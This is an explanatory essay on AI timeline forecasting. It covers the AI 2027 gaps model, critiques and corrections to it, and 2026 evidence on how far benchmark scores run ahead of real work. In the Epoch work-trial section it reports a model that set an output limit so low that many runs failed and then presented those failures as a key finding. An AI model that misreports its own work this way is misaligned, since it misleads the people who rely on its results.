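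According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, so Jurkovic's median was too early. The AI Futures Project reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, two other authors of AI 2027, had also expected faster progress on RE-Bench that year. But the result was well ahead of another forecast, that scores would reach 1 only in 2027, which the document cites and calls too conservative.

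### Seven gaps

A system that saturates RE-Bench can change about 250 lines of code in a small project with feedback from a program on how well it is doing. The forecasters defined a series of milestones between that and the superhuman coder. Each milestone includes the previous one's requirements and adds another, so AI has to reach them in order and the forecasters could add up the times between them.

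The table gives their estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate, as medians with 80 per cent ranges.

| Gap | What the AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete projects of about a month, with 80 per cent reliability | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Work in codebases of 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
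| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact work of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Do it 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
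| Unknown gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon gap is converted into months by counting doublings. Lifland's median estimate was that a system would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 2.7 hours when it saturated RE-Bench, and would need a horizon of about 89 hours to reach the next milestone. That is five doublings, or 15 months at his median of three months each. The simulation draws all three numbers from wide ranges and lets the doublings speed up or slow down, which raises the median to 18 months.

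The cost estimate also starts from a measured trend. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. A 30-fold saving takes ten months at that median rate and almost 18 months if prices fall tenfold per year.

There is much less data on the other gaps. For engineering complexity, Lifland guessed that the larger codebases were equivalent to four times as much code, or two doublings. He allowed three months per doubling, then halved the six-month total because no other demand would be rising at the same time.

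To estimate the gap for missing feedback, Jurkovic used METR's results on messier tasks, where success is harder to check. AI reached a given success rate on messier tasks about 15 months later than on less messy ones when the tasks were short, and about seven months later when they were long. His median estimate was only three months because he expected earlier milestones to have closed much of this gap. Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges together, with help from an OpenAI model. Both forecasters estimated small gaps for parallel projects and specialisation because they thought the earlier milestones would already require most of the same skills.

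The two gaps with measured trends (time horizon, and cost and speed) add up to 25 months for Lifland, 22 for Jurkovic and 26 for FutureSearch. The other five gaps, which the forecasters had to estimate by judgment, add up to 18, 11 and 48 months respectively and account for almost all of their disagreement.

### Why FutureSearch expected longer gaps

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch calls missing feedback the biggest point of disagreement. AI companies train their systems on work that people or programs can grade, and grading a long project takes time. If a software task takes a person six months, Schwarz finds it hard to imagine researchers taking much less than six months to build an AI that can do it, since they would need that long to produce examples or check the results. FutureSearch also noted that AI agents on RE-Bench consulted the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts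 did so 3.4 times.

Lifland argues that the gap is shorter because a long project with clear tests still contains many vague smaller tasks, so a system that can finish such a project has already practised working without feedback. If that is right, companies don't need to grade six-month projects from start to finish. But Lifland also admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while affecting real work less than he would have expected. That experience supports FutureSearch's larger estimate, though it doesn't show that the gap is 18 months rather than ten months.

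The dispute over large codebases is similar. Lifland treated the number of lines an AI can handle as another quantity that doubles at regular intervals. FutureSearch thought that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of work from anything in the data. Training for it might require artificial examples of good large changes, which could be slow to produce. For the unknown gaps, Schwarz worried most about communication, since a team of agents has to agree on who does what and how to combine the results.

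### From gaps to dates

All the ranges are lopsided. The model uses a lognormal distribution for each gap except the time-horizon gap, which comes from its own simulation. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the gap's length follows a bell curve, so its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. For Lifland's feedback gap, the median is √(0.8 × 45), or 6 months, but the average is almost 21 months because a few very long delays pull it up.

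The simulation also draws the lengths of the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, on the assumption that if one gap proves hard to cross, the others probably will too. If the gaps were independent, there would be a 52 per cent chance that at least one of the seven fell in the slowest tenth of its range, so even a typical total would often include a long delay. Correlation makes the long delays happen together, which shortens the typical total but lengthens the longest ones.

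The forecasters then allowed for AI speeding up its own development. They assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI would speed up only the first half. Let s₀ be the speed of algorithmic progress when RE-Bench saturates, s₁ its speed when the superhuman coder arrives (both relative to 2024), and G the total gap in months at the 2024 rate. If the speed grows exponentially as AI crosses the gaps, then:

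calendar time = G × 2 ÷ ln(s₁/s₀) × ln[s₁(1 + s₀) ÷ (s₀(1 + s₁))]

Lifland's medians were about 1.17 for s₀ and 8.5 for s₁, which shorten his 42.5 months to 22. Jurkovic's s₁ was 5.5, and his 32.6 months become 19. The forecasters also subtracted about a month because companies have better models internally than they release. Adding the results to the median dates for RE-Bench gives the second half of 2028 for Lifland and the middle of 2027 for Jurkovic. FutureSearch's gaps, with Lifland's speed-up, give about the end of 2029.

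| Forecaster | Median from the simulation | 80 per cent range | Median after other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2025 to 2044 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2026 to after 2050 | 2033 |

The simulated medians can be later than these simple sums because skewed gaps usually add up to more than the sum of their medians. Growth also slows in the model, from 2028 for the research workforce and from 2029 for computing power. This slowdown affects FutureSearch's forecast most because its gaps extend furthest beyond those years. The last column includes each forecaster's allowance for influences outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy.

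In May 2025, Lifland revised the model, and his median moved from December 2028 to March 2030, with an 80 per cent range of February 2026 to 2095. The largest change, about eight months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns, where each improvement in software takes more research than the last. Slower growth in the number of researchers added about four months, and slower growth in computing power about two. He did not change his estimates for the individual gaps other than the time horizon.

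### The assumed ceiling and the conflict between trends

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the forecast. The forecasters answered in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

One of titotal's objections was that the forecasters had guessed the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve. When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already achieved, so it never reached 1.5. The forecasters had good reason to reject that result, because the designers' solutions score 1 and AI passed that level within the year. They defended their guess as a reasonable judgement based on human scores and on METR's estimates of the highest possible score for each task.

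But METR's estimates average only 1.67 across the seven tasks, and the assumed distribution gives less than a one-in-ten chance that the ceiling is that low. A logistic curve through the record scores from the start and end of 2025 (0.60 and 1.13) reaches 1.5 in October 2026 if the ceiling is 2.0, in February 2027 if it is 1.67, and in August 2027 if it is 1.55. If the ceiling is 1.5 or lower, the curve never reaches 1.5. The original document reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year, which was true of the ceilings it tried, but those were all comfortably above the 1.5 threshold.

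In the critique, titotal also pointed out that the fitted curve was not used in the simulation. The forecasters replied that they had published their own ranges and the reason for adjusting the curve, but they agreed that the text was unclear and corrected it. They also largely accepted titotal's view that the RE-Bench step was pointless, and said they had kept it because they lacked time. A forecaster who already has a trend in time horizons can start from today's value and doesn't need to guess the horizon at a later date.

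Starting from that later date also created a conflict between the two forecasts. In early 2025 the 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes. In Lifland's median forecasts, it rose to 2.7 hours by late 2026, doubling every five or six months. But he assumed it would double every three months once RE-Bench was saturated, even in the simulations where the doubling time was supposed to stay constant.

The forecasters replied that the two horizons used completion times for different groups of people. METR timed competent professionals, while the gaps model assumed top experts, and converting expert times to professional times multiplies the horizon by perhaps five. This correction resolves the conflict for Lifland, whose horizon then doubles about every three and a half months before saturation and every three months afterwards. But Jurkovic expected saturation about a year earlier, so the same correction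 introduces a new inconsistency, with the horizon doubling in less than two months before saturation and then slowing to three. The forecasters conceded that their handling of the doubling time was not ideal.

The most important error Titotal found was in the speed-up calculation. Lifland intended the extra speed from AI to grow exponentially from a small base, but the code applied that growth to the total speed. As a result, algorithmic progress in the simpler time-horizon forecast reached 3.06 times the 2024 rate by the halfway point, instead of the 1.87 times he intended. When extended back to earlier years, the faulty calculation also implied that AI had slowed research down.

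Correcting the mistake delayed the median of that simpler forecast by nine months. In the sum for the gaps method above, it raises Lifland's 22 months to 26. The forecasters paid titotal and Peter Johnson, another critic, $500 each. All the corrections, including a few of the forecasters' own, moved the median of the time-horizon forecast from August 2027 to November 2029.

### Gaps that no one has listed

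Other readers objected to listing gaps at all. They argued that people are poor at predicting which abilities a job requires, so once AI has crossed the listed gaps, people tend to discover more, as engineers did with driverless cars. Lifland answered that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job than RE-Bench is, but he agreed that chess is a warning, since people once thought it would require general intelligence.

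The model's term for unknown gaps addresses this criticism. It is a sensible addition and can cover a forgotten step about as large as the listed ones. If companies need five extra months to make agents work together reliably, Lifland's 5.5 months already cover the delay. The upper end of the range, 30 months, also leaves room for one much harder step.

Allowing for unknown gaps has little effect on the central date, though. They make up 13 per cent of Lifland's total, 9 per cent of Jurkovic's and 20 per cent of FutureSearch's. The speed-up then shortens them along with everything else, so Lifland's 5.5 months delay the arrival date by less than three months. The estimate is also a guess, because forecasters can't measure a step they haven't identified. People who have drawn up a careful list of obstacles are likely to underestimate what they have left out.

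The term for unknown gaps can't correct a mistake in how the model turns gaps into dates. If research speeds up less than expected, every gap takes longer, including the ones the forecasters estimated correctly. The term also doesn't help much if a missing ability depends on a new idea rather than more of the same progress, because it measures the delay in months at the 2024 rate. The 2025 corrections were mostly to how the model turns gaps into dates. Lifland's revision in May moved his median by 15 months, more than five times the delay from his unknown gaps.

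In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced both forecasting methods. It drops RE-Bench, extrapolates the time horizon trend, and replaces the list of gaps with a single optional one. Its forecast for full automation of coding is three to five years later than the earlier model's, in significant part because it projects less help from AI before that point.

Lifland also made a cruder adjustment in April 2025, moving his overall median from the simulation's December 2028 to 2030, mostly because he expected whatever the model left out to cause delays. Looking back in December, he thought 2030 had been the better estimate. Unlike a term inside the model, an adjustment to the final date can allow for bugs and bad assumptions as well as missing steps. But it is still a guess, and it may move the date the wrong way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives later medians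 for full coding automation, 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland, but by August 2026 both had moved to earlier dates again.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said that one of the two main weaknesses of forecasts from time horizons is the wide disagreement over how capable an AI must be to take over coding. Replacing seven guesses with one makes the model simpler but that disagreement harder to examine. The old table showed that FutureSearch and Jurkovic were 15 months apart on missing feedback and less than a month apart on parallel projects.

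## How far test scores run ahead of performance at work

The AI 2027 forecasters listed the gaps between passing a test and doing a job, but they had to guess most of the delays because they had few measurements of AI at work. In 2026, several organisations gave AI systems real tasks or asked the people who normally do the work to judge the results. Their findings give a rough idea of how long after passing a test AI can do the job, and whether that delay is growing.

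### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system changes the code, and a program runs the project's tests to see whether the change works. But the code also needs to be well written and not break anything else. METR (2026) therefore asked maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, to review AI-written changes.

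Four maintainers judged 296 changes to three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, according to The Decoder). The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR mixed in fixes written by people, without identifying them, and used the acceptance rate for those fixes to correct the results.

After this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. LeadDev reports a range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model. Some of the rejected changes were poorly written, some broke other code, and some didn't do what they were supposed to. On average, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to daily.dev.

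The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 26 points during 2025, so a 24-point shortfall equals about 11 months of progress, or more than two and a half years if we start from the higher score that OpenAI announced just before the year began. Both estimates assume that acceptance rises as fast as scores do. If maintainers always rejected half of the changes that passed, even a system with a perfect score would have only half of its changes accepted, and no benchmark score would correspond to 80 per cent acceptance. METR found some evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than scores, but this finding is weaker than its main one.

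The agents in the study couldn't revise a rejected change in response to reviewers' comments, as a human programmer normally can, so METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit. The 24-point shortfall applies to agents that work without feedback. A forecaster whose threshold allows agents to revise their work after human review should expect a shorter delay.

### A work trial at Epoch AI

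Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People grade the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100 per cent means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

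Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they are roughly level at the top of the ECI. A forecaster who measured the gap on the ECI would estimate that both models' developers had about the same distance left to go.

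The trial's own scores are also hard to extrapolate. If the two rounds are comparable, the best Claude model gained 17 points in about three weeks and the best OpenAI model gained none. At those rates, Anthropic would close the remaining gap in mid-December 2026 and OpenAI never would. Hong and colleagues warn that models may have met the easier requirements first, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean that AI is 65 per cent of the way to automation. For example, models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into practical experiments.

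In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last weakness could delay progress on the others, because a system that can't recognise better work gains little from revising its own.

AI can already do some work tasks well enough to be useful. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre at a contractor's level. But when Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work in February, AI failed every task. One task was to build an interactive website based on an economic model. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed vastly from those of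 the real model.

Removing tasks that AI can do also keeps the average score down, so a forecaster should count the tasks on which AI has reached the standard and track the average on the rest.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers a much larger amount of work. The company estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

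| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The two rates differ by 2.4 in log-odds. The log-odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 1.05 in seven months, so at that pace the two types of task are about 16 months apart. A single estimate of the delay between test scores and performance at work therefore can't be right for both.

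The rates depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. They may keep back tasks they expect agents to fail, which inflates the rates. They may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which hides some of the progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and a company with a smaller budget might not get the same results.

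The arrival date can also depend on how success is defined. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A forecaster who accepts occasional help will therefore get an earlier date than one who requires the agent to finish alone.

### Naam's factor of 33

The writer Ramez Naam used such company data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong. He puts the 80 per cent time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes in OpenAI's research and 9 minutes in Google's. On METR's scale, the same models have horizons of roughly 9 and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

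We can check Naam's 16-minute figure by fitting METR's logistic formula to OpenAI's two October success rates, using the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length. This gives a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes, matching Naam's figure. But 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in either band, so small errors in the rates change the 80 per cent horizon a lot. If agents had completed 33 per cent of the longer tasks instead of 35, it would be 24 minutes. At 37 per cent, it would be less than 10 minutes.

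The values on METR's scale are estimates too. Naam converts the models' ECI scores into time horizons, so any error in the conversion carries over into the ratios. ErnestScribbler's possible timing error could also make METR's horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

Comparing results at 50 per cent success avoids most of this extrapolation. Faisal reports that METR's November measurements put the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 hours. That is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes from OpenAI's own tasks, so the gap is still a little over four doublings.

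Part of the gap may come from differences in whose working time is used. METR's human times are close to those of a new hire, while OpenAI's estimates may refer to researchers who already know the code and would need less time for the same task. The AI 2027 forecasters put the difference between top experts and competent professionals at perhaps fivefold. If that applied here, the factor of 18 would fall to less than four, or about two doublings.

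Naam's post also answers critics' objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some real tasks may be impossible. Outsiders can't test the objection about Anthropic's lead because Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. That objection matters most for a larger pair of ratios in the post, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which compare company work with a reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. These ratios may partly reflect differences between the companies' models.

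The third objection changes the numbers most. Suppose one task in five was impossible, perhaps because the request was unclear or the approach could never have worked. OpenAI's agents would then have completed 57.5 and 43.75 per cent of the possible tasks in October, and their 80 per cent horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 16. Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to about 12. The share of impossible tasks is unknown, but agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, so the share for that kind of task can't have been much more than a fifth.

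Both of Naam's horizons also lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI. If the same holds for company research, a small gain in ability could raise a 9- or 16-minute horizon to 30 minutes. Most of these corrections make the gap smaller, but they don't remove it, and some may overlap.

METR itself had warned in January that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently, and that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against people who read METR's chart as a forecast of unattended work than against the measurements.

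### A fixed delay or a growing one

Whether the gap is growing matters more for a distant threshold than how large the gap is. If horizons at work are always 1/32 as long as horizons on tests, both double at the same rate. Horizons at work then reach every threshold five doublings later, which is 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

If horizons at work double more slowly, the delay depends on the threshold. Let k be the current ratio between the two horizons, and let W and T be the doubling times at work and on tests. Then:

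delay = W × log₂(k) + (W − T) × log₂(target ÷ current test horizon)

The second term is zero if the doubling times are equal. Otherwise, it adds the same number of months for every doubling between the current test horizon and the target.

Naam argues that the gap is growing because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The company's success rates for March and October support this at 80 per cent reliability, but not at lower reliability. The table shows the task length at which agents would reach each success rate, calculated by fitting METR's formula to each month's rates.

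| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 35 per cent, the doubling time at work was nearly as short as the 3.6 months METR found on tests. At 50 per cent it was somewhat longer, but the difference could easily come from an error in the rates. If the March rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had been 21 per cent instead of 23, the doubling time would be 3.6 months, and if it had been 25 per cent, 6.9 months.

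The 80 per cent horizon barely changed because the success rate rose more, in log-odds, on the long tasks than on the shorter ones. This made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on very short tasks. Agents may really be learning to handle longer work without becoming much more dependable on simple work, but impossible tasks would produce the same pattern. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible in both months, the 80 per cent horizon rose from 19 minutes to 44, and its doubling time was 6 months instead of 19 months.

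The next table shows, for each of these possibilities, when AI can do a month-long task (160 hours) with 80 per cent reliability, counted from October 2026.

| Assumption | Current horizon | Doubling time | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, using Naam's estimate for OpenAI's models | 8.8 hours | 4 months | March 2028 |
| OpenAI's work, at the same rate as tests | 16 minutes | 4 months | November 2029 |
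| OpenAI's work, if a fifth of tasks are impossible | 44 minutes | 6 months | September 2030 |
| OpenAI's work, at the fitted rate | 16 minutes | 19 months | May 2041 |

The fixed delay is 20 months, but the slowest rate adds another 11.5 years. Measuring success rates on tasks of 10 to 60 minutes would help most to settle the question, because that part of the curve is currently extrapolated.

### Different delays for different work

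Benchmark scores don't always run ahead of performance on software tasks that a computer can check. Redwood Research estimated that AI's time horizons on very large, easily checked tasks are about 20 times as long as METR's figures. A company that only needs a program to pass a fixed set of tests may therefore not need to add a delay to its forecast. If people must also accept the code, METR's maintainer study supports adding about a year, though the delay may grow.

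Much everyday research work is harder to check. For this work, the evidence favours a roughly fixed delay between test scores and performance at work, as long as people remain available to help. On OpenAI's internal tasks, success doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other within seven months. METR's earlier results on messy tasks are also consistent with a fixed delay. Todd notes in a newsletter essay on METR's chart that AI improved at a similar rate on the messier tasks. However, none of the tasks was as messy as original research.

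The OpenAI data tentatively suggest that the delay is growing for unattended work at 80 per cent reliability. It is too early to use a doubling time of 19 months, but a forecaster shouldn't assume four months either.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction (Newsroom America). Benchmarks also favour checkable tasks, so training that raises their scores may do much less for other work. Kapoor and his co-authors still expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change.

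Models still fall short on the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the results, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two tasks are too few to show whether the delay for judgement is fixed or growing. The training methods give a reason to expect it to grow, and no measurements so far justify estimating the arrival date for this kind of work by adding a standard 20 months to a date from METR's chart.

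## When the pace of progress itself changes

Adding 20 months to a date and multiplying a number of doublings by a doubling time both assume that progress will be as fast next year as it was last year. But progress comes from chips, researchers and ideas, and the supply of each can grow faster or slower than before. If the pace changes, a forecaster can measure a gap correctly and still miss the arrival date by years.

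### Effective compute

Forecasters who want to allow for this often measure progress in effective compute instead of months:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find methods that reach the same result with fewer calculations, so a method that needs a third as many triples the efficiency.

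Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. If companies stopped increasing their training compute, effective compute would grow only threefold a year and take two years to grow ninefold, so progress would be half as fast.

A forecaster also needs to relate effective compute to test results. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues assume that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the ECI. They put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. A threshold of 221 points is therefore four years away if effective compute keeps growing at its present rate.

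The two factors are not entirely separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his made-up example, a method saves about 10 per cent in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If training runs stopped growing, some efficiency gains would disappear too. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

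Effective compute has a mixed record as a basis for dates, and using it still requires a forecast of how fast it will grow. The AI Futures Project recounts that Cotra estimated in 2020 how much effective compute would be needed to match the human brain, and arrived at a median of 2050 for human-level AI. A later model by Davidson gave 2040. Chips and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with newer data the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

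### A four-year gap at different speeds

Take a gap that would need four years to close at the old rate. At double speed it takes two years. If the speed starts at the old rate and doubles every year, the progress after t years, counted in years at the old rate, is:

progress = (2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2

Setting this equal to 4 gives t = log₂(1 + 4 ln 2), or about 1.9 years. That is almost the same as the time at a constant double speed, because the slow start cancels out the fast finish. For other gaps, the two assumptions give quite different dates.

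| Speed compared with the old rate | One-year gap | Four-year gap | Ten-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Constant double speed | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Starts at the old rate, doubles every year | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Starts at double speed, doubles every year | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Three-quarters speed | 1.3 | 5.3 | 13.3 |

The last row shows what happens if growth in training compute halves, assuming that half of all progress comes from training compute and half from algorithms. The four-year gap then takes 16 months longer to close. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance of such a slowdown in the near future, as companies reach limits on chip production, energy, investment and recruitment. The delay could be longer, since researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

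Opposite changes can partly cancel out. If algorithms improved twice as fast while growth in training compute halved, progress would run at 1.25 times the old speed, and the four-year gap would take 3.2 years. A forecaster who looked only at the benchmark would see a mild acceleration but not the two changes that caused it.

### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model extends METR's time horizon trend against effective compute instead of calendar time. It also includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, the research improves algorithms, and better algorithms increase effective compute, which makes the next AI better.

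The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which lets a company run experiments sooner but doesn't help it choose better ones. The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that makes a company's human researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers.

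Whether progress keeps speeding up in the third stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. In the fastest simulations, superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) arrives a few months after the superhuman researcher. In the slowest, the acceleration fades until companies get more chips. In December, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year after an automated coder.

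Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The model's dates have moved a lot. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now assumed a shorter doubling time and a lower time-horizon requirement. By August his median was November 2027, about two years earlier than it had been less than nine months before.

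### Extrapolating uplift

The August revision added two ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive that don't depend on the time horizon. The forecasters prefer the one based on uplift. Its simple version needs only three numbers: the present uplift U, the uplift U* at the threshold, and the time D it takes for uplift minus one to double.

time to arrival = log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1)) × D

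The next table starts from Kokotajlo's inputs of 2, 20 and five months and changes one at a time, counting from mid-August 2026.

| Changed input | Doublings | Wait | Arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
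| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |

Each alternative has some support. Lifland and colleagues derived the doubling time of 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and their full model has a median threshold of 32. The average answer in Anthropic's April survey was an uplift of 4, while 1.2 is the top of the range METR measured in an experiment with programmers. METR thought its range was too low because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

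The threshold has little effect on the arrival date, which is the method's main advantage over the time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. The present uplift has a much larger effect because the formula subtracts one from it. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 leaves 0.2 instead of 1 after the subtraction, which adds almost a year. The present uplift is also the number on which surveys and experiments differ most.

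The second new method extrapolates the leading company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Kokotajlo, who had picked the inputs before seeing the results, was struck that revenue, uplift and the time horizon all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he alone chose the inputs and the forecasters admit they may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views.

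### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Outsiders mostly had to guess how much AI was speeding up AI research until METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

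METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times that is a judgement. The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, where growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A gap that would take four years to close at the earlier rate would take 25 months at 1.9 times that rate, or 17 to 32 months across the interval.

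Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from all other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which would make the wait 34 months. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

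The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the recent unreleased models rule this out, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR's time horizons, which cover mainly public models, don't show a doubling of the pace either. The best horizon doubled every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and about every four months from Opus 4.5 to November 2026, when it reached about 40 hours. At twice the earlier pace, it would have reached nearly 500 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but the difference is far larger than METR's usual margin of error. A forecaster who uses a recent doubling time of 3.6 months should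 not halve it because of the Anthropic result, since that number already includes any speed-up in the public models.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change in pace. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI had traced an earlier speed-up to reasoning models, so faster progress alone doesn't prove that AI is doing the research.

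Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said it had taken out confidential details that might help rival companies speed up their own work. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that the public evidence is incomplete, but not how much the redacted evidence would strengthen the case.

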